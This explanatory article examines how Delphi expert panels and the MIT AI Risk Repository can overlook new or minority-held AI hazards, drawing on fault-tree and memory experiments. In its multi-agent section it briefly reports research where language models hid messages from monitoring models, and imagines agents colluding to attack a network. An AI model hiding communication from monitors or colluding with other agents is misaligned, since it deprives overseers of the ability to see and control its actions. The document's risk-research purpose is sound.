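# How consensus methods for identifying AI risks lose new hazards and hazards raised by one expert

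## How expert panels draw up lists of AI risks

Governments, companies and researchers often ask a panel of experts which dangers from artificial intelligence deserve attention first. The experts rate a set of possible harms, and the organisers combine the ratings into a list with the most worrying harms at the top. A common method is the Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which members see a summary of the group's answers and may then change their own.

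An expert panel has to identify hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, and rank them by how likely and how severe the harm would be. (A hazard together with its likelihood and severity is a risk, though lists of AI risks often use that word for both.) Organisers often use one questionnaire for both jobs. If they include a trivial hazard, the panel's low ratings move it to the bottom of the list, and the mistake wastes only a few minutes of everyone's time. But the ratings can't correct for a serious hazard that the organisers left out, because the panel never rates it. More experts, a finer scale or another round would make the scores of the listed hazards more reliable, but wouldn't add the missing one. The finished ranking doesn't show a gap either, because the listed hazards fill every place from first to last.

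### Why RAND devised the method

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s in a study for the US Air Force. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Their experiment, which stayed secret for about ten years, asked seven people to choose, as a Soviet planner would, which American industries to bomb, and to estimate how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a set amount. The seven, four of whom were economists according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, answered five questionnaires about a week apart. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, reports that the largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about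 three times the smallest at the end.

According to *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), RAND turned to expert opinion because a calculation would have required costly data collection and computer models almost too large for the machines of the time. Even then, guesses about Soviet policy would have dominated the result.

Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, described three problems with committees, and the Delphi method was designed to address each. The member who talks most tends to sway the group, though experiments had found no significant link between that influence and competence in the subject, so the method uses anonymous questionnaires. Irrelevant talk drowns out relevant talk, so the organisers control the summary that panel members see. Group pressure rewards compromise, so the result is statistical rather than negotiated. Dalkey and Helmer, quoted by the research methods reference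 site Sustainability Methods, also worried that face-to-face argument too often produces "an inclination to close one's mind to novel ideas". Protecting unfamiliar ideas was therefore among the original reasons for the method.

### The procedure, round by round

The organisers first recruit a panel of experts. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) recommends between five and 20 experts from different specialities, though it acknowledges that there is no firm rule. *‘More of an art than a science’?* (Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty, 2021) gives examples of panels with as few as five members and others with more than a thousand. Members answer separately, and in many studies they never learn who the others are.

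Brown gives the example of a panel asked how many people will live on earth in 2000. In the first round, members each write down a figure and rate their own competence on the question. The organisers work out the median (the middle answer) and the interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the answers) and send both back. In the second round, members may revise their figures, and they give reasons. Some expect birth control to spread and keep the total low, while others expect medicine to cut the death rate. In the third round, members read a summary of those reasons and criticise the ones they find unconvincing. In the fourth, they read the criticisms, with majority and minority opinions set out, and each give a final figure. The median of the final figures is the group's answer.

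Few studies are this thorough. Organisers often ask only for a number, as Rowe and Wright note, and never collect written reasons for extreme answers.

The organisers decide when to stop partly by judgement. Rowe and Wright advise continuing until the answers are stable, and three rounds are generally enough for this. They warn against adding rounds to force agreement on people who have real grounds to differ. Many studies also set a consensus threshold, the share of members who must agree before an item counts as settled. Drumm and colleagues cite a review of 100 Delphi studies in which percentage agreement was the most common definition of consensus. The thresholds ranged from 50% to 97%, with a median of 75%. After the last round, the organisers write a report that gives the group's figure for each item or lists the items that met the threshold.

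### Open first round or ready-made list

World population is a convenient example because the question is set in advance, whereas a panel on AI risks must first decide what to rate.

In the classical procedure, the panel draws up the list itself. Members name the issues that matter to them in their own words, the organisers consolidate the answers into one questionnaire, and members begin rating the issues in the second round. The American company TRW did something close to this in the 1960s. Brown reports that 27 of its technologists each listed technical events likely in the next 20 years, and that the combined list had about 400 events.

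An open first round takes a lot of work. Sankaran, Ang and Hase describe one in *Delphi Method*, from a study of leadership in two Australian care organisations. They gave respondents four weeks to answer a set of open questions. The first asked for the five most essential capabilities of a leader, and 74 people sent in 256 answers to it. The team merged these into 64 items and sent them back for a vote, but only 53 of the 74 took part. At the same rate, a panel of 272 experts, the number who rated 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would return more than 900 answers to one such question.

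The "modified" Delphi starts from a seeded list. The organisers write the items, usually from published work, and members start rating at once. Rowe and Wright explain that a structured first round is simpler for both the organisers and the panel. Using the same list also makes results comparable across panels, which they are not when each panel invents its own headings. A list from the literature covers risks that researchers have already documented, some of which panel members writing from memory would surely forget. Some organisers add open questions to such a list.

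Linstone and Turoff list common reasons why Delphi studies fail. The first is that organisers impose their own preconceptions by specifying the questions too closely, which leaves no room for other perspectives. In Rowe and Wright's count, Delphi groups did better than ordinary meetings in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in one. But the experiments they reviewed invariably used structured rounds, with questions that the researchers had written. Delphi groups therefore have a respectable record of answering set questions, but these experiments provide almost no evidence about whether a panel will notice that a question is missing.

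### Six points at which a hazard can drop out

On a hypothetical panel of 30 people assessing the risks of AI, one member interprets for asylum seekers in court. She has noticed that translation software turns halting testimony into smooth prose. Every sentence is accurate, but judges take the smoothness as a sign that the story was rehearsed, and they believe the applicant less. None of the other 29 members has come across this problem.

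An expert who knows of an AI hazard in the courtroom receives a questionnaire with two dozen items, including discrimination, loss of privacy and false information. She rates each one. No item reminds her of the courtroom hazard, so she doesn't mention it and the panel never assesses it.

An expert who thinks of a hazard missing from the list can't add it if the form contains only rating scales. A comment box helps only if the organisers turn comments into items for the next round. Some studies accept a suggestion only when two members make it, which excludes hazards that only one member knows about.

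Suppose the form has a blank line and the expert writes her risk there. The organisers now have a few hundred suggestions to merge, and because hers looks like "inaccurate output", they merge it into that item. This loss is easy to miss because her risk seems to have survived. But the panel is now rating a different risk, and a developer could remove every translation error without reducing the harm in the courtroom. To guard against this, Sankaran and colleagues kept one respondent's own wording for each merged item and let the voters see the answers behind it. When they later went back to the raw answers, they still found points that were missing from the voted result, such as the need for a leader to work well in an uncertain environment. They do not trace whether those points were lost in the merging or in the vote, or were submitted under another question.

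If the item reaches the panel in the expert's own words, it still has to pass the threshold. At 75%, 23 of the 30 members must call it serious, so she needs the agreement of 22 colleagues who have never seen it happen. Averaging the ratings also gives her knowledge little weight. Suppose she rates the hazard 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other 29 members, who know little about it, rate it 2. The median is 2 and the mean is 2.1. If she had known nothing about the hazard and also rated it 2, the median would be the same and the mean would be 2.0.

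The summary then shows her that she is the only member who gave a 5. Drumm and colleagues report that members whose first answers are furthest from the mean tend to change them most in later rounds. She may change hers because someone has given her an argument, or just because the other 29 members disagree with her. As a safeguard, the classical procedure invites members whose answers fall outside the middle half to give their reasons anonymously. Rowe and Wright suspect that when organisers send back only numbers, the feedback may encourage the group pressure that the method was meant to prevent. Anonymity protects her from a domineering colleague, but it doesn't hide the size of the majority. It also prevents the others from knowing that the 5 came from the only member who works in a court. Linstone and Turoff warn that when organisers ignore disagreement, discouraged dissenters drop out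 and leave "an artificial consensus".

Suppose the expert keeps her rating at 5 through the last round. The organisers publish the ten items with the highest mean ratings, and hers is not among them. Dalkey did not aim for unanimity and considered a spread of opinions in the final round normal, but readers can use that spread only if the organisers publish it.

The hazard can disappear even if it is likely to pass each step. If it had an independent 80% chance of passing each of the six steps, it would reach the reader about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

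### Novel hazards, minority-flagged hazards and false alarms

The interpreter's hazard was at risk of being lost because no item on the list described it and only one person knew about it. Either problem can occur without the other. A novel hazard is one that no category of the list in use describes, however many panel members know about it. If fifteen of the thirty members had noticed the problem with translated testimony, the form would still have had no line for it. A minority-flagged hazard is one that only one member or a few members raise or rate as serious. It may have been on the list from the start under a familiar name, as when one engineer gives attacks on power grids the top rating and the others give them a low one.

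Novel hazards and hazards flagged by a minority of experts need different remedies. A novel hazard needs a way onto the form, such as an open first round, a blank line whose entries are followed up, or a list that the organisers keep revising. For a minority-flagged hazard, the organisers need to act later in the process, by asking the outlier for reasons, having somebody check them, and reporting the spread of ratings as well as the average. Neither remedy can replace the other, because a blank line doesn't help a hazard that is already on the form but being outvoted, and a table of ratings leaves out any hazard that nobody rated.

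Part of a panel's job is to filter out errors. Many concerns are raised by only one person because they are mistaken. In the bombing experiment, the highest first estimate was about 100 times the lowest, so at least one of those two experts was wrong by a factor of ten or more. Dalkey observed that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one of its members, and he thought the group should actively suppress it as part of its task. On questions whose answers researchers could check, he found that the median moved towards the truth more often than not. If each of thirty members had three private worries and one worry in thirty were sound, a panel that passed everything on would give readers three real hazards and 87 false ones to sort through.

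We think this is right, but only for some of the six losses. Filtering out a warning requires someone to consider it and judge it weak. If the form does not bring a hazard to mind, or has no line for it, the other members never consider it. If the organisers merge it into a broader item, the members consider it under the wrong description. They weigh the hazard itself only in the vote and the revision that follows, and even there agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Brown describes a RAND trial with almanac questions in which feedback drew one group's answers closer together, but the group's second-round estimate was no more accurate than that of a group without feedback. Dalkey conceded that RAND could not tell whether the procedure had any way of reducing the effect of misinformation.

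## The fault tree experiments: why people do not notice what a list leaves out

An expert may know about a hazard and still not think of it while filling in a form that has no line for it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people behave this way by showing them a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. Some people saw a version with half of the main branches removed, and the researchers checked whether they allowed for the missing reasons.

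### What a fault tree is

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a system could fail. They write the failure at the top and its possible causes underneath, then add the causes of each cause, and stop when they reach events simple enough to estimate directly. According to *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, Watson introduced the idea at Bell Telephone Labs in the early 1960s for the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile.

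The structure of a fault tree determines how to calculate the chance of failure. If any one of four independent causes is enough to produce a failure, and each has a 1% chance of occurring in a year, the chance of a failure that year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. An analyst who forgets one of the four gets 3.0%, which is too low, but not by much.

The error can be far larger when an accident requires several parts to fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor has five cooling systems, each with a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But if the analyst has overlooked a kind of fire that would disable all five at once, and such a fire has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, the true risk is about a million times the calculated one. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same three psychologists, Slovic, Fischhoff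 and Lichtenstein, describes a real fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the designers had not kept the electrical cables apart.

They also reprint a fault tree for a salt mine that stores radioactive waste. Its branches include accidental drilling, volcanic activity and the impact of a large meteorite, which somebody had to think of before anyone could estimate its probability.

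### The car that would not start

The full diagram for the car had six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. Most had specific faults listed underneath, such as lights left on with the motor off. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car wouldn't start, and to divide them among the branches. They warned the students in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

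One group of 93 students saw the full diagram. A second group of 29 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third group of 26 saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Since removing branches from a diagram doesn't change why cars fail, students who allowed for the missing branches would assign those branches' whole share of failures to "all other problems".

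| Average number of delays out of 100 | Full diagram | No starting, ignition or mischief branch | No battery, fuel or engine branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other problems" if students had allowed for the gap | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

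In the second group, "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8 delays out of 100, but it rose only to 14.0. These are the figures people usually quote from the experiment, as 0.08, 0.14 and 0.47. The missing branches accounted for 39 delays out of 100, and the students moved only about six of those to "all other problems". They assigned the rest to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, which were still on the page. The third group did slightly better and moved about 15 of the 53 delays that belonged to its missing branches.

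Even that small rise may overstate how much the students remembered. When people divide a total among categories, they tend towards equal shares, which would be about 14 out of 100 on a form with seven lines and 25 on a form with four. Some of the rise in "all other problems" could therefore come from the shorter form, without any student having thought of the starter motor.

Slovic and colleagues report that a second study found the same result. It also found that people who saw a pruned diagram gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason. If this holds for other topics, a panel with a short list of AI risks might underrate both the missing risks and the overall danger from AI. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people judged the causes it covered more important. The way organisers divide risks under headings can therefore affect a ranking even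 when the list is complete.

### Did the mechanics do better?

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full diagram and attributed 6.0 of every 100 delays to "all other problems". Sixteen saw the diagram without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and attributed 21.5 to "all other problems". Based on the first group's estimates, they should have attributed 44.1.

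Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gap as lay people. We think this is a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", against 16% for the students who saw the same pruned diagram. With groups of 13 and 16, the difference could be partly luck. But a later experiment, the first in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), also found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors, though they still didn't adjust fully.

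Expertise helps, but the mechanics' figure for "all other problems" was still less than half of what it should have been, even though they repaired such machines for a living. A mechanic who blames the battery soon finds out whether a new one solves the problem. Experts on AI risks rarely get such quick corrections, so we see no reason to expect them to do better than the mechanics.

### Forgetting the missing causes or trusting the list

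The students may have forgotten the missing causes because nothing on the page reminded them, or they may have trusted whoever drew the diagram to include everything important. Organisers need to know which explanation is right, because telling a panel that the list is incomplete could correct misplaced trust but wouldn't help someone remember the ignition system. The original instructions already included such a warning, and the students still fell far short.

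Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, repeated the experiment with managers in the hospitality industry, using a fault tree about a restaurant's problems. The managers also gave too little weight to the "other" category. Dubé-Rioux and Russo attributed most of this shortfall to availability, the tendency to judge something as common when examples come easily to mind.

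Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, then tested three explanations against each other. To test trust, they varied how credible the story behind the fault tree was. If people relied on the list because they trusted its source, a less credible story should have made them assign more probability to "all other problems". To test memory, they asked people to come up with causes of the fault themselves. They also had people sort causes into categories, because a cause missing from the list may seem to belong under one of the remaining headings.

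The main cause of the shortfall was availability. None of it came from credibility, although people had clear ideas about what a believable fault tree looks like. Ambiguity about where a cause belonged added to the error whenever the designers of the tree hadn't removed it. For example, a driver who turns the key and hears only a click might blame either the battery or the starter motor. If the form has no branch for the starting system, the driver can reasonably put the fault under "battery". The organisers of an AI panel make a similar mistake when they file the problem with translated testimony under "inaccurate output", but here the respondent makes it alone, before the organisers see anything.

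Forgetting therefore explains the result much better than trust does. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* distinguishes two processes that "forgetting" could refer to. People may give "all other problems" a low figure because they recall few examples, or because recalling examples feels difficult. In one experiment, some participants had to produce more reasons for a failure than others did. These participants found the task harder and gave "all other problems" a smaller share, even though they had more examples in front of them. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that such problems are rare. In further experiments, this feeling of difficulty influenced people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the examples they recalled.

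This finding suggests that trying to fix a list by asking for "ten further risks" could backfire. On a mixed panel, the members who know least about AI may struggle to think of ten and conclude that the original list was nearly complete. Asking for one or two might mislead them less, although nobody in these experiments was judging AI risks.

### How examples get in the way of new ideas

In the fault tree experiments, people failed to think of causes that nobody had shown them. Other experiments have found that seeing some items can make the rest harder to recall.

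Slamecka (1968), in *An Examination of Trace Storage in Free Recall*, had people learn a list of words, then gave some of them part of the list to help them recall the rest. These people tended to recall fewer of the remaining words than people who got no help, although they should have recalled more if memory links the words of a list together. Psychologists call this part-list cueing and still disagree about its cause. The words provided may keep coming to mind and block the others, or they may disrupt the order in which a person would have searched their memory.

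Jansson and Smith (1991), in *Design Fixation*, found a similar problem when people had to invent something. They gave designers a task and showed some of them an example solution with deliberate flaws. One task was to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece, and the example had both. Designers who had seen it were more likely to include the forbidden parts. They also produced about as many designs as the others, so counting their ideas would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, the organisers of an AI panel can't tell from a long list of write-in suggestions whether members have looked beyond the printed items, because many of the suggestions may be variations on those items.

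These effects differ from anchoring on a number, although both start with something the organisers show the respondent. In an example of anchoring given by Slovic and colleagues, researchers asked people for a range that had a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it did so 20% to 50% of the time. The usual explanation is that people start from their best guess and move too little in either direction. They are still thinking about the right quantity, and someone can challenge their figure with evidence. When a list stops a hazard from coming to mind, the respondent has no figure to correct. Seeing other members' ratings can anchor a panel, but only for hazards already on the form.

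The laboratory tasks differ from a risk assessment. Slamecka's participants had learned the words shortly before, and forgetting one had no consequences. A printed list is less likely to make an expert overlook a hazard she has studied for years than something she noticed once or has never thought of as a risk from AI.

### The case for checklists

The same experiments are also a good argument for using lists. Students who saw the starting, ignition and mischief branches attributed 39 out of 100 delays to them, while students who didn't see those branches mostly failed to allow for the causes they covered. The printed branches evidently reminded people of causes they would otherwise have neglected.

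Memory experiments support this too. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, had students learn words from several categories. Students who saw the category names during the test recalled more words than students who didn't, mainly because the unaided students had forgotten whole categories. This is compatible with Slamecka's result because the prompts were different. A category name directs people to a part of memory they haven't searched, whereas a few words from the list draw their attention to items they already have. On an AI form, the heading "courts and tribunals" might remind the interpreter of what she has seen, but the line "inaccurate output" probably wouldn't.

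*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a checklist in operating theatres at eight hospitals. The death rate fell from 1.5% before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% afterwards. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no significant fall in deaths across 101 hospitals, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A surgical checklist contains steps that the team already knows are necessary, so these studies do not show whether checklists help people discover dangers that are not on them.

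Experts who work without a list also have biases. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers over a year. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides did, but the papers printed about three times as many articles about homicides. People's estimates of deaths from each cause had a correlation of about 0.70 with the coverage. The coverage may have shaped people's beliefs, or editors may have printed what readers already cared about. Either way, a panel that writes its own list will probably include many hazards that were recently in the news, and may miss slow or undramatic ones.

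A list improves recall of the hazards on it, but may reduce attention to those it leaves out. Organisers can get most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm by asking members to name hazards themselves before showing them the list.

### How far the results apply to AI panels

The students in the car experiment had more help noticing omissions than people get from most AI questionnaires. They had an "all other problems" line, a warning that the categories were incomplete, and an instruction to estimate how much was missing. A panel member who only rates printed items has none of these.

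The size of the effect doesn't carry over to panels that rate each AI risk separately. The students had to divide 100 delays among the branches, so any they failed to assign to "all other problems" went to another branch. When a panel rates each risk separately, leaving one out doesn't automatically raise the scores of the others. The experiments also removed causes that most drivers know about. An AI hazard may be missing because nobody has discovered it yet, in which case a reminder wouldn't help.

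A large panel is also much more likely to notice that a hazard is missing if many members know about it than if only one does. Suppose all 30 members know about the hazard, and each has an independent 10% chance of thinking of it while filling in the form. The chance that at least one of them writes it down is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the organisers require two members to name it, the chance is still about 82%. The true figures would be lower, because every member reads the same list, which may keep them all from thinking of the same hazard. But if only the interpreter knows about the hazard, the chance that anyone writes it down is 10%.

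We don't know of anyone who has run the pruned-list experiment on AI risks, but it would not be difficult. Organisers could take a standard list, such as the one with 24 categories that AI researchers often use, and randomly give half of a panel the full list and the other half only 16 of the categories. Each expert would divide 100 points of expected harm among the categories on their list and a line for "all other risks". If experts allow for gaps, those with the short list should give "all other risks" as many points as those with the full list give to that line and the eight missing categories combined. The organisers could also ask a third group to name risks before seeing any list, and count how many of the eight they name.

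## The AI Risk Repository: how the most comprehensive list was built and what came late to it

The standard list with 24 categories comes from the AI Risk Repository, a free online database maintained by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several partner institutions. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team copied every risk from lists that others had published and sorted them under common headings. The first version, from August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 documents. The version they published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 has 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

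Slattery explained the repository's purpose in an announcement by MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. Research on AI risks is scattered across journals, preprints and industry reports, and he worried that decision-makers would rely on incomplete overviews and develop "collective blind spots". The team's counts suggest his worry was justified, since the median document in the current version covers eight of the 24 risk categories, or subdomains, and no document covers more than 20. A panel that based its questionnaire on one typical paper would miss about two thirds of the subdomains.

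### Searching for published classifications

On 4 April 2024, the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. They looked for documents that mentioned AI and contained both a word such as "risk" or "harm" and a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review". Including the experts' suggestions, they had 17,288 different articles, too many for two screeners to read.

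They therefore used ASReview, a program that learns from the screeners' decisions and puts the articles most likely to be relevant first. One of their conditions for stopping was 50 irrelevant articles in a row. They screened 7,945 articles and left the other 9,343 unread.

As a check, the team had chosen four key papers that the program should find. It found three, but the fourth was still several thousand places down the queue, which the team attributed to a bug. When they switched to a different model, they found it within the first two articles. This check worked only because the team already knew the paper existed, so it could not show whether the program had missed a paper that none of them had heard of.

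The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The database search had found only 21 of these, and following citations had added another 13. Experts suggested the remaining nine after the team showed them the provisional collection and asked what was missing.

Five members of the team then copied each risk into a spreadsheet with its original name, description and page number. They tried to keep to what the authors had written, without interpreting it.

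### Fitting the risks to an existing framework

Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers start with a published classification, try to place every item in it, and change the headings when items don't fit. The team started with a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which divides the risks of language models into six areas with 20 types. The team chose it because it was among the most cited and most comprehensive.

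One member of the team tried to place 100 risks in the initial taxonomy, which had six domains. Many of those that didn't fit concerned failures of AI systems or weaknesses in their security, so the team added a seventh domain. They also added subdomains for competitive pressure and failures of governance. After placing another 100 risks, they reworded headings that applied only to language models. They then placed the remaining 577 and split one subdomain into two, one for AI systems that pursue their own goals and one for AI systems that have dangerous capabilities. The final taxonomy had seven domains, such as "misinformation", divided into 23 subdomains.

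Starting from a framework was much faster than sorting 777 risks from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the framework acts as a "lens" on everything that follows. One person placed each risk and consulted the others when necessary. If a risk belonged in several subdomains, it went into the one that seemed most relevant. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could count as misinformation or as malicious use.

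The team also sorted the risks by cause, recording whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each question has a third answer, "other", so there are 27 possible combinations. In the current version, seven of these each contain less than 2% of the risks. One of the seven is harm that an AI system causes intentionally before deployment. Organisers could show a panel these seven combinations and ask what might belong in them. That would direct members to possibilities that few authors have written about, whereas the subdomains mostly remind them of familiar ones.

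### How often each subdomain appears

The table gives the percentage of documents that mention each subdomain, with some names shortened. Two documents contained no risks that the team could classify, so the percentages are based on 41 documents in 2024 and 72 in 2026.

| Subdomain | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 54% | 60% |
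| Loss of privacy | 61% | 56% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 59% | 56% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 41% | 51% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 46% | 49% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 34% | 44% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 37% | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 32% | 38% |
| False or misleading information | 39% | 37% |
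| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 34% | 37% |
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 32% | 34% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 27% | 34% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 34% | 33% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 24% | 33% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 32% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 27% | 30% |
| Governance failure | 32% | 27% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 20% | 26% |
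| Competitive dynamics | 12% | 21% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 20% | 16% |
| Polluted information and loss of a shared reality | 12% | 16% |
| Multi-agent risks | – | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | 2% | 3% |

The rarest subdomain is AI welfare and rights, which covers the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can feel. Only two of the 72 documents mention it. Five mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other.

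These percentages measure how often authors write about a risk, which may have little to do with how likely or severe it is. They also count some authors more than once, because the collection includes three overlapping classifications by Weidinger and colleagues, and two documents each from teams led by Wirtz, Hendrycks and Bengio. A subdomain can therefore look well established because the same people have listed it several times.

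The repository is also worth using because it covers rare subdomains. If organisers picked five of the 72 documents at random and combined their lists, they would have about a 70% chance of missing multi-agent risks. The current repository includes that subdomain even though few authors have written about it.

### What the method cannot find

Suppose the court interpreter from the earlier example writes an article about translated testimony. The team would have rejected it under the rules for the first version, because it concerns a single sector and a single kind of risk and doesn't propose a classification. The team also excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and anything not in English.

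These rules make sense for a team that wants broad classifications and has limited time. In pilot searches, the extra types of document had added a lot of screening and few relevant results. But people often first describe a new hazard in these types of document. A doctor who suspects that a chatbot has reinforced a patient's delusions is more likely to write a case report or a comment than a taxonomy of AI risks. The hazard can't enter the repository until someone includes it in a general classification and the team finds that classification.

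If an author did include the interpreter's hazard in a general classification, a member of the team would have to choose a subdomain for it. "False or misleading information" doesn't fit, because every sentence of the translation is accurate. "Unequal performance across groups" is closer, but the judges may draw the wrong conclusion even if the software works equally well for everyone. The team member would probably choose it anyway, because every hazard has to be assigned to a subdomain.

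The spreadsheet would still contain the original wording, so a reader who searched its 1,725 entries could find the hazard. But a panel that rates only the subdomains, like the 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks, doesn't see the individual entries, and each subdomain covers about 70 of them on average.

A rare hazard can keep its own category. In the first version, AI welfare had its own subdomain although only one document, a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues, had raised it. Lethal autonomous weapons had their own heading in an early draft, but the team dropped it in the next one and covered such weapons under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". A panel member who is very worried about autonomous weapons but not about AI-written malware has to give both the same rating. The number of documents evidently didn't determine which hazards got a separate heading,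 so a few people had to decide which differences were worth one.

### Multi-agent risks: a late addition

The August 2024 version had no subdomain for harm from interactions between AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The 2026 version has one. It covers agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate, agents whose different goals bring them into conflict, and agents that cooperate in ways people don't want, which the team calls collusion.

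Slattery and colleagues illustrate failed coordination with a test of driving models, some of which had learned American customs for letting emergency vehicles through and others Indian ones. The models shared the goal of clearing the road but blocked it in 77.5% of the scenarios. For collusion, Slattery and colleagues cite research in which language models hid messages to each other in ordinary text, and equally capable models assigned to monitor them failed to detect the messages.

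The team must have added the subdomain after August 2024, probably in 2025. Their description of it relies mainly on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Hammond and colleagues published in February 2025. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), from December of that year, also announced plans to change the risk definitions in 2025 based on new frameworks.

The team probably added the new subdomain because the new documents contained risks that didn't fit the existing headings, the same reason it had extended the original framework. All five documents with multi-agent risks joined the collection after the first version. The report by Hammond and colleagues covers only multi-agent risks, and the team placed all of them in the new subdomain. The report might not have qualified under a strict reading of the 2024 rules, which excluded documents on a single category of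 risk.

Two of the five documents, by Anwar and colleagues and by Gipiškis and colleagues, date from 2024, so researchers had described multi-agent risks before the list had a category for them. But most research and policy discussion had focused on single agents, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* points out in presenting the work of Hammond and colleagues.

Even in the 2026 version, none of the original 43 documents has a risk under the new subdomain. Perhaps none mentioned the problem, or the team placed such risks under other headings in 2024 and left them there. Suppose one of the documents had warned that trading agents from different companies might learn to keep prices high together. "Competitive dynamics" would have been a poor fit, since it covers companies and countries that cut corners on safety to win a race. "AI pursuing its own goals" would have suggested a single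 system that disobeys its owner, but each of these agents may be doing what its owner wants. An expert rating either heading would probably not have thought of agents that are dangerous only in combination. A developer who tested each agent separately would not find this danger either.

A panel using the August 2024 list would find no entry for a hazard in which a group of agents, each meant to work in isolation, found a way to communicate and attacked a company's network together. The entry was added late compared with the research, but in time for a panel that met in the spring of 2026 and used the current list.

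### Comparing the list with real incidents

Another way to test a list is to compare it with harms that have already happened. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared developers' and researchers' concerns with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The developers' concerns came from nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on the website Hugging Face. The researchers' concerns came from the MIT repository.

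Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and safety, while researchers focused more on broader effects on society. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, although these were common in the real incidents.

The repository has had a subdomain for "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" since its first version, so a panel that rates every subdomain would consider fraud. In the 2026 version, 37% of the documents mention this subdomain, but it accounts for only 5% of the risks. Organisers who want a shorter questionnaire might drop it if they keep only the subdomains with the most entries, assuming that researchers write most about the harms that matter most.

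The incident database is also biased, because it relies heavily on news reports. A scam with a cloned voice makes a good news story, but a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI may never be recorded as an incident. Comparing the list with incidents can therefore reveal neglected harms that are sudden and visible, but is much less likely to reveal slow ones.

### How the team adds to the list

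According to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, the team warned that the list might lack emerging risks and risks specific to one field, and that their own biases might have affected it. Neil Thompson, one of the team, described it as a starting checklist that would help them see where organisations were neglecting known risks. The repository suits this purpose well because a company can check which subdomains its safety plan doesn't address.

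The team keeps revising the list to address gaps, and calls it a living database. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes it as regularly updated and as "a common frame of reference" for researchers, companies, auditors and others. Anyone can copy the database and adapt it.

Anyone can also suggest a missing document or risk through a form on the website. When experts recommended documents for the first version, one member of the team checked them against the inclusion rules. The team then extracted the risks from those that qualified and placed each one in a subdomain. If enough risks don't fit, the team can change the subdomains, as it did for multi-agent risks.

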